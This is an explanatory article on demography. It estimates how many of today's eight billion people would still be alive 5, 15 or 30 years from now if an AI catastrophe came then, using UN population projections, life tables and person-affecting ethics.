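# How many people alive today would still be alive when an AI catastrophe came

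## What is being counted, and why does the date matter?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes the deaths of a large part or all of humanity. Writers who ask how many lives are at stake usually start by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the eight billion people now alive. A 10 percent risk gives 800 million expected deaths, where "expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

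The same calculation is used to value work that reduces the danger. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) assumes a 10 percent risk from AI and that thirty years of extra spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. ("X-risks" are existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a ruin from which humanity never recovers.) Eight billion times 10 percent times 1 percent gives eight million lives. The calculation keeps the number of people at eight billion even though the spending lasts three decades.

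A sum of this kind gives the same answer for a catastrophe next spring as for one in thirty years, although people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. At a steady 60 million deaths a year, a round figure a little below the present number, 1.8 billion people would die in thirty years. Some of them would be children born after the start of the count, but most would come from today's eight billion, of whom a little over six billion would remain. Someone who is 75 now would have to reach 105 to be among the victims. A catastrophe thirty years away could still kill eight billion people or more, because births would have outnumbered deaths, but those killed could not all be people alive today.

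### Three different counts

The number of people alive today who will still be alive when the catastrophe comes is N × S(t), where N is the number of people alive today, t is the number of years until the catastrophe, and S(t), the surviving share, is the fraction of them still alive after t years. S(t) begins at 1 and can only fall, since nobody can join the group late. Demographers call such a group a cohort, meaning people they follow through time because all of them experienced the same event in the same period. The event is usually birth in a given year, but here it is being alive on the starting date.

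The people exposed are everyone alive on the date of the catastrophe, whether or not it kills them. They include the survivors from today and also the people born in the interim, which means born after today and still alive when the catastrophe comes. (A baby born in 2030 who dies in 2031 belongs to neither group.) With B(t) for the people born in the interim:

people exposed = N × S(t) + B(t)

After thirty years, everyone still alive from today's population is at least thirty, and everyone born since is younger. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports United Nations projections in which world population keeps rising, passing ten billion in 2061 and peaking at around 10.3 billion in 2084.

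The number of people the catastrophe kills also depends on how deadly it is. If it kills a fraction k of everyone alive at the time, the number killed is k times the number exposed. For extinction, k is 1. It is lower for Lifland's comparison case, a full-scale nuclear war, for which he used an estimate of five billion deaths on average out of eight billion people. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but left its inhabitants alive, k would be 0, although everyone would still be exposed.

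Suppose, in round numbers, that six billion of the people alive today are still alive in thirty years, along with four billion born in the meantime. A catastrophe that then killed half of these ten billion people, regardless of age, would kill five billion, including three billion who are alive today. Using today's population of eight billion would overestimate how many of today's people were still alive and underestimate how many people were exposed. Both errors grow the later the catastrophe comes, at least until world population peaks.

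### Who needs the count of survivors?

Anyone who wants to know how many people an AI catastrophe would kill needs the people exposed. The survivors matter most to someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, so that preventing future births harms nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended the idea that future people do not count morally in 1973. As *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, a catastrophe could still be among the worst things imaginable on such a view, because it would cut short every life then in progress. (The forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.)

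That gives a case for reducing the risk without appealing to distant generations, and Gregory Lewis (2018) tried to quantify it in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. His cost model assumed that a billion dollars was spent in 2018 to lower the chance of extinction that year. In a caveat, he considered the same investment made in 2028 against that year's risk. He wrote that it would be worth less on a view that counts only people alive in 2018, because some of them would have died and people born since would carry little moral weight. He concluded that such views have a fairly short time horizon and are especially sensitive to risks in the near future.

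Lewis also saw that the answer depends on which person-affecting view one holds. Some versions count whoever will in fact exist at the time. On these versions, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills, even though none of them was alive when it was planted. The relevant count is then everyone exposed to the catastrophe, with no correction for people who die before it. A reader objected that almost anything we do now changes who will be conceived later, so a view concerned with particular people can't easily treat the bomb's unborn victims as fixed. The objection has some force. It gives anyone who takes "particular people" strictly a reason to return to counting people alive today who would still be alive at the time, but that implies that a bomb is more acceptable the longer its timer.

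It is easy to switch between the two counts without noticing. Lewis estimated that if all 7.6 billion people living in 2018 died at once, 247 billion years of life would be lost. Someone replied with an older model, which assigned 25 years of healthy life to each of the 9.8 billion people expected in 2050 and reached 245 billion, and called the two totals very similar. They are close only by coincidence, because the second total covers the population of 2050, and a great many of those people had not yet been conceived when Lewis wrote.

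A commenter on Lifland's post raised the correction again. Lifland had done the common calculation, multiplying eight billion by a risk spread over the whole century. The commenter replied that this overstates what people alive today stand to gain, because they will make up a shrinking share of the population as others replace them. Those still alive will also be older, so their remaining life expectancy will be lower. An estimate in years of life needs both adjustments, but only the first is needed for an estimate in lives.

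The commenter added that the adjustment would strengthen Lifland's thesis that giving these risks top priority may require caring about future people. Another reader noted that donations to global-health charities mostly pay for work done within a year or two. When someone compares malaria nets with protection against a disaster decades away, the adjustment therefore lowers the estimated benefit of the protection but barely changes that of the nets.

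Neither Lewis nor the commenter estimated the size of the effect. Lewis called the later investment "less attractive", and the commenter said the value would diminish "non-negligibly" over a century. Whether the reduction is 2 percent or 40 percent depends on how many people there are at each age and the death rate at that age.

### Life tables and population projections

The death rates come from a life table. For each age, it gives the chance of dying before the next birthday and the number of people, out of an imaginary 100,000 newborns, who live to that age. The chance of surviving from one age to another is the number who reach the later age divided by the number who reach the earlier one. The *Guide to interpreting past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives an example using the death rates of 2024. At those rates, 99,167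 of 100,000 girls reach the age of thirty and 3,063 reach a hundred, so a woman of thirty has a 3.1 percent chance of living to a hundred.

The table is broken down by age because the risk of death varies so much with it. Fewer than one in a hundred of those girls dies before thirty, while a British man of 99 has a 33 percent chance of dying within the year. How fast a group shrinks therefore depends heavily on how many old people it contains, and a group with no newcomers gets older every year.

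The 3.1 percent comes from a period table, which assumes that death rates stay at their level in one year. A cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates that forecasters expect for each year of their lives. With the cohort table, the same woman's chance of reaching a hundred is 11.7 percent. The gap is wide because the calculation runs seventy years ahead and concerns survival to an extreme age. The choice of table matters much less for a man of fifty. His remaining life expectancy is 31.6 years with constant death rates and 33.7 years with projected ones. The Office for National Statistics warns that the assumed changes in mortality become less reliable further into the future.

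The standard source for ages and death rates worldwide is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). It has annual estimates from 1950 to 2023 and projections to 2100 for 237 countries and areas, by sex and single year of age. *Insights from the World Population Prospects* (2025), a set of slides by Patrick Gerland, who heads the team that prepares the data, says that full updates come every two years, so a new edition would have been due in 2026. But on 22 October 2026 the UN Population Division's homepage still featured the 2024 edition and listed no successor.

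The projections work by bookkeeping. The demographers begin with the number of people of each age and sex in a country on 1 January. They apply death rates for each age, work out the births from the number of women of each age, add the migrants who arrive and subtract those who leave. Everyone still present is now a year older, and the procedure starts again. In total:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

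The migration term is zero worldwide, because every emigrant is an immigrant somewhere else. The UN Population Division adjusts its country migration figures so that they sum to exactly zero.

A rough check on the 60 million deaths in the opening example follows from the same equation. The 2024 edition counts 4.7 million babies born to mothers under 18 in 2024 and puts them at about 3.5 percent of all births, which implies some 134 million births a year. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on the UN projections, has 8.23 billion people in mid-2025 and 8.30 billion in mid-2026, an increase of 69 million. The difference between 134 and 69 leaves roughly 65 million deaths a year. (The years do not quite match and the 3.5 percent is a rounded number, so the last digit means little.)

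Most people quote the medium projection. For each country, the UN Population Division simulates many possible futures for births, deaths and migration, and the medium projection follows a central path through them. In this projection, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and average life expectancy at birth rises from 73.3 years in 2024 to around 77.4 in 2054.

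These projections change between editions, sometimes by a lot. Ten years before the 2024 edition, the Division put the chance that world population would stop growing within this century at about 30 percent. It now puts the chance at 80 percent, and it expects about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did then. One reason it gives is that birth rates have been lower than it expected, particularly in China.

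Revising the forecast of future births changes the number of people exposed to the catastrophe but not the number of survivors from today's population, because people born later are not part of that population. Gerland's slides apply the same reasoning to two successive censuses. Apart from counting errors, the size of a group already born at the first census changes by the second only through deaths and migration. Births affect only the youngest age groups. Migration cancels out worldwide, so S(t) depends on the ages of the people alive now and the death rates they will face.

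## How can the survivors be worked out from population tables?

The most direct way is to take today's population one age at a time and work out how many people of each age will last until the catastrophe. The chances come from a life table: with l(x) for the number of people in the table who reach age x, someone who is x now has a chance of l(x + t) / l(x) of living another t years. Multiplying that chance by N(x), the number of people now aged x, gives the survivors from that age. Adding up the ages gives the survivors from the whole population:

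survivors = sum over all ages x of N(x) × l(x + t) / l(x)

Dividing the result by N gives the surviving share, S(t).

### Fifteen years in a town of 10,000

GeoRank, a website that compiles statistics on countries, has a world life table for 2026 that draws on the UN's. If 100 newborns faced the death rates of 2026 all their lives, 83.1 would reach sixty and 61.4 would reach seventy-five. A sixty-year-old therefore has a 73.9 percent chance (61.4 divided by 83.1) of living another fifteen years.

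An imaginary town of 10,000 people, each exactly 5, 30, 55 or 75 years old, shows how the ages combine. The town is a crude model of the world, where about a quarter of people are under 15 and a tenth are over 65, according to GeoRank.

| Age now | People now | Age in 15 years | Chance of surviving | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 20 | 95.2 / 96.5 = 98.7% | 2,466 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 45 | 90.8 / 93.9 = 96.7% | 3,868 |
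| 55 | 2,500 | 70 | 71.0 / 86.6 = 82.0% | 2,050 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 90 | 18.3 / 61.4 = 29.8% | 298 |
| All | 10,000 | | | 8,682 |

After fifteen years, 8,682 people, or 86.8 percent of the town, are still alive. The 75-year-olds are a tenth of the town but account for 702 of its 1,318 deaths, while only 34 of the 2,500 children die. If the table's death rates for the old were 10 percent too high, the number of survivors would change noticeably, whereas the same error for the children would change it by only three or four.

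The full calculation has a row for every age and has to account for birthdays. A census records people as 60 until they turn 61, so they are sixty and a half on average, but the figures in a life table refer to exact birthdays. The usual correction is to replace l(60) with the average of l(60) and l(61), and l(75) with the average of l(75) and l(76). This lowers a 60-year-old's chance of living fifteen more years from 73.9 to 72.9 percent. If the townspeople's birthdays were spread over the year, the town would have about 36 fewer survivors.

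At the upper end, the table stops at age 100, and anyone now over 85 who lived another fifteen years would be older than that. Counting them all as dead makes little difference to the estimate, because there are not many 86-year-olds today and fewer than one in twenty of them would live to 101 at current death rates.

### Why the death rate of a closed group rises

INED's *All countries*, a table from France's national institute for demographic research, repeats the UN's medium projection for the world in 2026. The projection is for 8.301 billion people, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per thousand, or 133 million births and 64 million deaths in the year.

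Some of the 64 million deaths are of babies born during the year, who weren't alive at its start. About 26 in every thousand newborns die before their first birthday, or 3.4 million out of 133 million, but some of them die in the following year. Subtracting all 3.4 million leaves 60.5 million deaths, or 0.73 percent of the people alive at the start, while subtracting none gives 0.77 percent. The true figure is between these, so today's population initially loses about 0.75 percent of its members a year.

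This rate is surprisingly low for a world where life expectancy at birth is 73.8 years. In a population whose size and age mix never changed, one person in every 73.8 would die each year, or 1.36 percent. The actual rate is little more than half that because the world has so many young people. INED's table shows the same effect. Europe has 11.4 deaths per thousand people a year and Africa has 7.5, although Europeans live about fifteen years longer. Europe's rate is higher because 21.4 percent of its people are 65 or over, compared with 3.8 percent in Africa.

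The world's death rate stays low partly because more than 130 million babies are born every year and, after a risky first year, enter the safest period of life. No newborns join the group of people alive today, and their risk of dying climbs steeply as they age. In GeoRank's table, the yearly chance of dying is 0.16 percent at thirty, 0.48 percent at fifty, 2.41 percent at seventy and 15 percent at ninety, more than doubling every ten years from fifty onwards.

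In the imaginary town, 64 people die in the first year, a rate of 0.64 percent. (The rate is lower than the world's because the town has no infants and nobody over 75.) In the sixteenth year, about 110 of the remaining 8,682 people die, a rate of 1.27 percent. The rate has nearly doubled, although the risk at each age has stayed the same. Deaths among the oldest people lower the rate slightly by removing those at highest risk, but the 2,050 survivors who have now reached seventy raise it by more. A calculation that kept the yearly rate at its starting level would therefore count too many survivors, and the error would grow with time.

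### Counting everyone who is old enough

There is a much quicker method, because age alone separates the survivors from the people born in the interim. The survivors in 2041 from the population of 2026 are the people aged 15 and over in the projection for 2041. For any number of years:

survivors = projected population aged t and over, t years from now

This method works for the whole world because nobody migrates into or out of it. It would fail for a single country, because the count of adults in 2041 will include immigrants who arrived after 2026 and leave out people who emigrated.

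This headcount and the age-by-age sum have to agree. With no migration, the people who will be 75 in fifteen years are today's 60-year-olds who survive until then, and they number N(60) × l(75) / l(60). That is also the entry for 60-year-olds in the age-by-age sum. Each age from fifteen upwards in 2041 matches an age from zero upwards in 2026 in the same way, so the two totals add up the same numbers. Anyone who gets different answers from the two methods must have used different death rates or dates.

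The UN Population Division publishes population figures for 1 January and for 1 July. Each July figure is the average of the January figures on either side. Either set works if it is used for both the start and the end of the calculation, but the two are easy to mix up. Dividing the number of people aged 15 and over in July 2041 by the whole population of January 2026 counts as survivors babies born in the first half of 2026, who were not in the starting population. At present growth rates, this makes the surviving share about 0.4 percent too high.

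Migration slightly alters the number of deaths in the projection, even though arrivals and departures cancel out. Someone who moves from Nigeria to Canada, for example, faces Canadian death rates from then on.

### A check from the totals

Someone who has only yearly totals can still test the result. Subtracting every death since the start from today's population takes away too many people, because some of the dead were born in the interim and were never part of the group. Adding them back corrects this:

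survivors = people alive today − all deaths in the interim + deaths among people born in the interim

If the town has 160 births a year, the world's current rate, 2,400 babies are born over fifteen years. At 2026 death rates, about 86 of them die within that time. Adding the 1,318 deaths in the original group brings the total to 1,404. Subtracting that total from 10,000 and adding back the 86 gives 8,682 survivors, as before. For the whole world over one year, subtracting 64 million deaths from 8,301 million people and adding back at most 3.4 million for babies born during the year gives between 8,237 and 8,240 million survivors.

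Over longer periods, yearly deaths by age are not quite enough to work out the deaths to add back, because a child who dies at the age of one during the second year may have been born before or after the start. The check is independent only if these early deaths are estimated from the death rates of infants and children. Taking all the births since the start and subtracting the children under fifteen who are alive at the end also gives the right number of deaths, but it makes the check repeat the headcount. Today's population plus births minus deaths is the whole population in fifteen years, and subtracting everyone under fifteen leaves the people aged 15 and over, which is the headcount figure.

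### Today's death rates and tomorrow's

GeoRank's table is a period table. The town's 55-year-olds will turn 65 in 2036, but the table gives them the risk that a 65-year-old faced in 2026. A cohort table would use the rate expected for 2036. Write q(x, y) for the chance that someone aged x at the start of year y dies during that year. A 60-year-old's chance of living fifteen more years is then

(1 − q(60, 2026)) × (1 − q(61, 2027)) × … × (1 − q(74, 2040))

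The period version has the same fifteen factors, but all of them use 2026 as the year. If death rates at each age fall over time, every factor after the first is too small, so the calculation overestimates deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that death rates at every age fall by 1 percent a year. A 60-year-old's chance of reaching 75 is then 75.7 percent by the cohort calculation, compared with 73.9 percent in the period table, which means about 18 fewer deaths per thousand people. The reduction is largest towards the end of the fifteen years, when their risk is highest and death rates have fallen furthest. For a child of five, the choice of table hardly matters over the same period because there are so few deaths to prevent.

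National statisticians make this kind of assumption explicitly. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) bases its forecasts on yearly percentage changes in death rates, which it calls mortality improvements and sets with advice from outside experts. Its *All data related to Past and projected period and cohort life tables* gives both period and cohort figures for the number of people surviving to each exact age from 0 to 100.

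Death rates can rise as well as fall. Life expectancy worldwide fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and passed its 2019 level in 2023. A period table from 2019 would have predicted too few deaths for the next two years.

A world table has a further weakness, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction from the first. The UN Population Division calculates the world's death rate at each age by adding up the deaths and the people in all countries. The rate for 75-year-olds therefore depends mostly on the countries that have many of them now, which tend to be countries where people live long. Today's children are distributed differently. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* reports that 45.8 percent of people in Niger are under 15, compared with 11.0 percent in Japan. By the time these children are old, a larger share of the world's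 old people will live in countries where death rates are now high. Today's world table overstates the children's chance of survival unless those countries catch up. The effect should be small over fifteen years, because most deaths in that time will be among people who are already middle-aged or old, but it grows with the length of the forecast.

The headcount avoids both problems because the UN Population Division projects each country's population separately and applies new death rates every year. Counting the people aged 15 and over in its 2041 projection is therefore equivalent to using 237 sets of cohort tables, one for each population.

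### How the UN projects death rates

The headcount can be only as accurate as those death rates. The UN Population Division starts with women's life expectancy at birth in each country and estimates how fast it will rise, which depends on the level already reached. Where life expectancy is very low, it rises slowly at first, then quickly as clean water, vaccination and basic medical care save infants and children. Later gains are slower because they come mainly from reducing deaths from heart disease, cancer and other illnesses of old age, and saving an old person adds fewer years than saving a child.

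The Division fits a curve of this shape to each country's record since 1950. When a country's own record gives little information, the curve depends more on the average experience of other countries. The Division then generates 10,000 possible paths for each country, with random ups and downs around the curve, and uses their average for the medium projection. To get life expectancy for men, it projects the gap between the sexes separately and subtracts it from women's life expectancy. It assumes that the gap will narrow once women's life expectancy reaches about 75.

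The model depends on an assumption about how long gains in lifespan can continue. In countries with reliable records of very old people, such as Sweden and Norway, the highest age at which any woman died has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. The Division reasoned that average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan forever, so it chose about that rate as the long-run gain in women's average lifespan.

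The demographers made other judgements too. They thought the model's results were too optimistic for 56 countries and territories, including Nigeria and Brazil, and too pessimistic for 24, including Pakistan and Japan, so they adjusted these using the experience of the leading countries in each region. They also left out the pandemic years when fitting the curves and assumed that almost every country would be back on its earlier path in 2024.

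Life expectancy alone does not determine how many of today's people will survive. If a country gains a year of life expectancy because fewer newborns die, nobody alive today benefits, since they have all been born already. If it gains the same year because fewer people die in their seventies, the surviving share goes up. The Division therefore has to translate each projected life expectancy into death rates by age, and it has three ways of doing so:

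- For 25 countries with very good records, including the United States, Japan and Germany, it extends the country's own past trends at each age and scales them to fit the projected life expectancy.
- For 204 countries and territories, among them China and India, it applies the pattern by which death rates at different ages have typically fallen elsewhere. Over the long run it blends this with a model life table, a standard table for populations with a given life expectancy.
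- For eight small places, such as Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands, it takes the rates directly from a model table.

For most people, then, the future death rate at age 75 comes from a general pattern fitted to their country's data. Even the present rate is often an estimate. According to the UN Population Division, about half of the world's countries lack detailed and accurate figures on deaths by age and sex, so it fills the gap with a statistical model based on the deaths of young children and of adults. Its *Model Life Tables* group the standard patterns into families, including Latin American, South Asian and Far Eastern ones, with ages up to 130.

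Actuaries, whose work includes estimating how long pensioners will live, have criticised the approach. The International Actuarial Association's *Actuarial Perspectives on World Population Prospects 2019* (2020), a review of an earlier edition, objected to basing projections solely on women's life expectancy at birth and the gap between the sexes. It said the UN had paid too little attention to death rates at older ages. It also expressed doubt that improvements would continue for eighty years, since they had recently slowed in several countries.

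The complaint about older ages matters here because most deaths in a closed group occur at those ages. The 2024 edition checked and adjusted its estimates of old-age mortality more than earlier editions did, but its projections still begin with women's life expectancy at birth. The doubt about eighty years of progress matters less for a catastrophe within thirty years. In the edition that the International Actuarial Association reviewed, remaining life expectancy at seventy rose by about one year every two decades. Even if that rise stopped completely, remaining life expectancy at seventy would be little more than a year lower in 2056 than if it had continued.

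### Which tables to use

The headcount requires only two figures from the UN's medium projection: the total world population in the starting year and the population aged t and over in the target year. Tables with single years of age work for any value of t. For 5, 15 and 30 years, the simpler tables in five-year age groups are enough, because the cut-off falls between two groups. The UN publishes its *World Population Prospects Indicators* as Excel files, with CSV versions for statistical software.

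The age-by-age method also needs life tables for every year up to the target date, which the UN Population Division provides. To follow people who are 60 in 2026, a reader can take the death rate for age 60 from the 2026 table, for age 61 from the 2027 table, and so on. Using the world tables will give an answer close to the headcount but not identical, because countries differ. An exact match would require a separate calculation for each country, with an allowance for migrants. The same collection includes the yearly numbers of births and deaths needed for the check from the totals.

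The UN also has a constant-mortality projection, which holds death rates at their 2024 level but otherwise matches the medium projection. Repeating the headcount with it gives the number of survivors if death rates stopped falling. The difference between the two results is how many people the expected improvements would keep alive until the target date, apart from a small effect from the years between 2024 and the start of the count.

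The starting population is also partly a forecast. The estimates in the 2024 edition end on 1 January 2024, so its figure for mid-2026 includes two and a half years of projected births, or about 330 million babies. In the UN's low-fertility projection, women have on average a quarter of a child fewer than in the medium one during these years, which would mean roughly 37 million fewer babies, less than half a percent of the world's population. Those babies would be missing from both the starting population and the survivors, so the surviving share would hardly change.

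## How many of today's people would still be alive after 5, 15 and 30 years?

If deaths follow the UN's medium projection, about 96 percent of the people alive in mid-2025 will still be alive after five years, 88 percent after fifteen and 72 percent after thirty. The projection doesn't include an AI catastrophe, so the rest die of other causes.

The count below starts on 1 July 2025, when the world had 8.23 billion people, according to UN figures reprinted in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). Each row gives the number of people in the projection who are old enough to have been alive on that date.

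| Years after mid-2025 | Year | Survivors (billions) | Surviving share | Deaths since 2025 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2025 | 8.23 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 2030 | 7.92 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2035 | 7.60 | 92% | 0.63 |
| 15 | 2040 | 7.23 | 88% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2045 | 6.84 | 83% | 1.39 |
| 30 | 2055 | 5.96 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 40 | 2065 | 4.97 | 60% | 3.26 |
| 50 | 2075 | 3.94 | 48% | 4.29 |

The deaths column covers only people who were alive in 2025. It leaves out children born later who die before the date in question.

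The rows for five and twenty-five years are more reliable than the others because they come from a nearly direct subtraction. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists the UN's figures for people under 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 in 2025, 2030 and 2050. The surviving share after twenty-five years is 78 percent. The other rows rely on interpolation. Their world totals come from a smooth curve through the UN totals for nearby years, and their numbers of children come from following each five-year group of births through Liu's figures. A count from the UN's full files might differ by a few tenths of a percentage point for periods up to thirty years, and by about one point at forty and fifty years.

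Over short periods, rounding can cause larger errors than interpolation. The United Nations rounds the world total for 2030 down to 8.5 billion. The population is growing by a little under 70 million a year, from 8.23 billion in 2025 to about 8.57 billion in 2030. Subtracting the 645 million children under five leaves 7.92 billion survivors, or 96.3 percent of the 2025 population. Starting from 8.5 billion would lower that share to 95.4 percent and overcount deaths by about 70 million.

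The yearly death totals support the higher figure. StatisticsTimes lists 63.1 million deaths for 2025 and 63.6 million for 2026. If the yearly total keeps rising slowly, about 320 million people will die over five years. About 17 million of them will be children born after the count began, which leaves a little over 300 million deaths among people alive in 2025, close to the 310 million in the table.

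### The thirty-year figure, step by step

Calculating the share of today's people who would still be alive after thirty years requires three numbers: the population in 2025, the population in 2055, and the number of people under thirty in 2055.

1. **The starting population.** This is 8.232 billion.
2. **The total in 2055.** The medium projection has about 9.67 billion people in 2050, which the United Nations rounds down to 9.6 billion. Buchholz has the total passing ten billion in 2061. A straight line between those points gives 9.82 billion in 2055. Growth is slowing, so more of the increase comes in the earlier years, and 9.85 billion is a better estimate.
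3. **The people under thirty in 2055.** Liu has 3.251 billion people under 25 in 2050. Five years later they will be between 5 and 29, and about 12 million of them will have died. Another 650 million or so will be under five, since that age group numbers 656 million in 2050 and shrinks slowly afterwards. Together they make 3.89 billion.
4. **The survivors.** Subtracting 3.89 billion from 9.85 billion leaves 5.96 billion people aged thirty or over. Dividing by 8.232 billion gives 72.4 percent.

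The second step is the least certain. Statistics Times has the world population reaching ten billion in 2058, three years earlier than Buchholz does. If that were right, the total for 2055 would be some 30 or 40 million higher and the surviving share would be almost 73 percent.

A reader with the UN's spreadsheet of five-year age groups can skip the interpolation by adding up the world's age groups from 30–34 upwards for 2055. PPgp's *wpp2024*, a package for the statistics language R, contains the same projections by single year of age. Its annual files date the population to midnight on 31 December, so the figure marked 2054 is the UN's figure for 1 January 2055. Its five-year files use 1 July, like the table above.

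If the count starts in mid-2026, the same shares apply to a population of 8.30 billion, so about six billion of those people would be alive in 2056. The opening example gave a slightly higher figure, a "little over six billion", despite starting from a smaller population, because it assumed a steady 60 million deaths a year. In the medium projection, deaths among today's people average about 76 million a year over the thirty years.

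### How the forecast compares with the past

The same count can be done for the past, where it depends much less on forecasting. Everyone aged thirty or over in 2026 was alive in 1996. StatisticsTimes lists 4.40 billion people in that age group, and its figures imply a world population of about 5.84 billion in 1996, so 75 percent of the people alive in 1996 are still alive thirty years later. Of the people alive in 1986, 65 percent are still alive after forty years, and of those alive in 1976, 52 percent are still alive after fifty.

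All three shares are higher than the ones in the forecast, which are 72, 60 and 48 percent. The forecast shares are lower because the population has aged, even though life expectancy at birth rose from 64.9 years in 1995 to 73.5 in 2025. The median age rose from about 24 to almost 31 over the same period, so a typical person now starts the thirty years about seven years older. Over thirty years, that higher starting age adds more deaths than the improvement in death rates prevents. The thirty-year share has fallen by about three points in thirty years, or a tenth of a point a year, so moving the starting date from 2025 to 2026 or 2027 hardly changes the result.

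Of the 7.95 billion people alive in mid-2021, 7.66 billion (96.3 percent) were still alive in mid-2026, which is close to the five-year forecast.

Published forecasts of the number of old people provide another check on the table. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, expects 20.7 percent of the world's population to be 65 or older in 2074. In a population of about 10.2 billion, that is 2.1 billion people, all of whom were at least 15 in 2024. Two billion people were under 15 in 2024, and if nine in ten of them live another fifty years, they add 1.8 billion survivors. The total is 3.9 billion of the 8.16 billion people alive in 2024, or 48 percent, the same as in the table's last row.

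### Who the survivors are

The 72 percent figure is an average, and survival varies widely between age groups. The next table combines StatisticsTimes figures for the number of people of each age in mid-2026 with survival chances based on the 2026 world life table used in the imaginary town example. The calculation assumes that death rates fall by 0.75 percent a year, a pace chosen to make the thirty-year total match the headcount.

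| Age in 2026 | People (billions) | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 15 years | Alive after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2.67 | over 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 20–39 | 2.43 | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 40–59 | 1.94 | 97% | 88% | 59% |
| 60–69 | 0.68 | 91% | 65% | 15% |
| 70 and over | 0.58 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Almost everyone under twenty today would still be alive when a catastrophe came, even if it were thirty years away. Liu puts the number of children under ten at 1.358 billion in 2015 and the number of people aged 15 to 24 at 1.345 billion in 2030, so 99 percent of that group should survive the fifteen years.

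Fewer than half of the people who are now seventy or over will be alive in ten years, and almost none will be alive in thirty. There are 584 million people of that age today. The UN Population Division expects 265 million people aged eighty or over by the mid-2030s, all of whom are about seventy or over now.

The share of people still alive after thirty years varies most among those now in middle age. About 76 percent of people now aged 40 to 44 would be alive, but only 37 percent of those aged 55 to 59.

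Another forecast shows the same pattern with a different age cutoff. Voronoi's *The global number of people aged 65+ is set to double* reports a UN projection of 1.7 billion people aged 65 and over in 2054. They are the survivors of about 3.7 billion people who were 35 or over in 2024, so 46 percent of that group would still be alive. For 72 percent of the whole population to survive the thirty years, about 94 percent of the people who were under 35 would have to survive.

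Most of the survivors would be people who are young now. People under forty are 61 percent of the population in 2026, but they would be 79 percent of the survivors in 2056, when they would be between thirty and seventy. People now sixty or over are 15 percent of the population but would account for half of all deaths over the thirty years.

Women would also be overrepresented among the survivors from the older groups. There are 106 men for every 100 women aged 20 to 24 today, but 59 for every 100 women aged 85 to 89, mainly because men die younger.

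### Young countries and old ones

*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives a median age of 19.5 in Africa and 43.1 in Europe. A rough life-table calculation suggests that about 80 percent of the people now living in Africa would still be alive in thirty years, compared with about 60 percent of those in Europe. The share for sub-Saharan Africa is close to Africa's overall. In Japan, where the median age is 50, the share is a little under 60 percent. These regional figures could be wrong by a few percentage points.

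Africa's lead would be much larger if people of the same age had the same chance of survival everywhere. In Nigeria, 40 percent of people are under 15 and 3 percent are 65 or over, while in Japan the shares are 11 and 30 percent. Worldwide, the chance of living another thirty years is about 96.5 percent for people under 15, 74 percent for those aged 15 to 64, and 3 percent for those 65 and over. At these rates, 81 percent of people in Nigeria and 55 percent in Japan would still be alive after thirty years, a gap of 26 points.

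The real gap is smaller because Nigeria, the younger country, has higher death rates, so its young adults are less likely to reach sixty. Life expectancy at birth is about 55 years in Nigeria and 85 in Japan. If we use death rates closer to each country's own, the share of Nigerians still alive after 30 years falls to somewhere between 70% and 80%, perhaps no higher than the world average, while Japan's share rises slightly.

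None of these regional figures comes from the headcount, because migration makes it unreliable for any single country. Qatar, an extreme case, has 3.17 million people. *Population Pyramids* puts its growth since 2000 at 392 percent, so it had only about 640,000 people then. Half of its present inhabitants are over 33, so about 1.6 million of them were alive in 2000. A headcount would treat all of them as survivors of the 640,000, which would give a surviving share of 250 percent.

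Emigration causes the opposite error. Moldova's population has fallen by 30 percent since 2000, and anyone estimating deaths from a headcount there would count everyone who had moved abroad as dead. Such cases are not rare, since the UN Population Division expects that through 2054 immigration will soften population decline in 50 countries and areas and emigration will help shrink the population of 14 others.

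For a single country, the solution is to take its present inhabitants by age and apply the country's own life table, as in the imaginary town. This gives the number who would still be alive, wherever they then live, if those who leave keep facing the death rates of the country they left. That assumption is wrong for individual emigrants, but it usually causes a much smaller error than counting every emigrant as dead and every immigrant as a survivor.

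### Why the losses speed up

In the first five years, about 0.75 percent of the people alive today die each year, or 62 million people. That share rises to 1.1 percent a year between the twentieth and thirtieth years, and to about 1.25 percent, or about 103 million people, between the fortieth and fiftieth. Because fewer people remain, each survivor's risk of dying rises more steeply, from under 0.8 percent a year to about 2.3 percent.

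This is partly because people age, as in the town of 10,000, and partly because younger generations are larger. Today's oldest people were born when the world had far fewer people, and many of their generation have already died, so only 341 million people are 75 or over. Younger groups are much larger, with 433 million people aged 55 to 59, 605 million aged 35 to 39 and 689 million aged 10 to 14. As each of these groups reaches old age, more people face a high risk of dying at the same time.

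In 1995, 17 percent of deaths worldwide were of people aged eighty or over. By the late 2050s, more than half will be, according to the United Nations (2024). Almost all of the people who will die at those ages then are alive now, and most are in their late forties or older.

Assuming a steady death rate overstates how many of today's people would still be alive after several decades. If today's population kept losing 3.7 percent every five years, as it does in the first five, 80 percent would be left after thirty years and 69 percent after fifty. Those figures are too high by about 600 million and 1.7 billion people, respectively. Over fifteen years, the error is only about one percentage point. In the UN's projection, today's population falls to half its size after about 48 years, in the early 2070s.

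## How far could future death rates change the answer?

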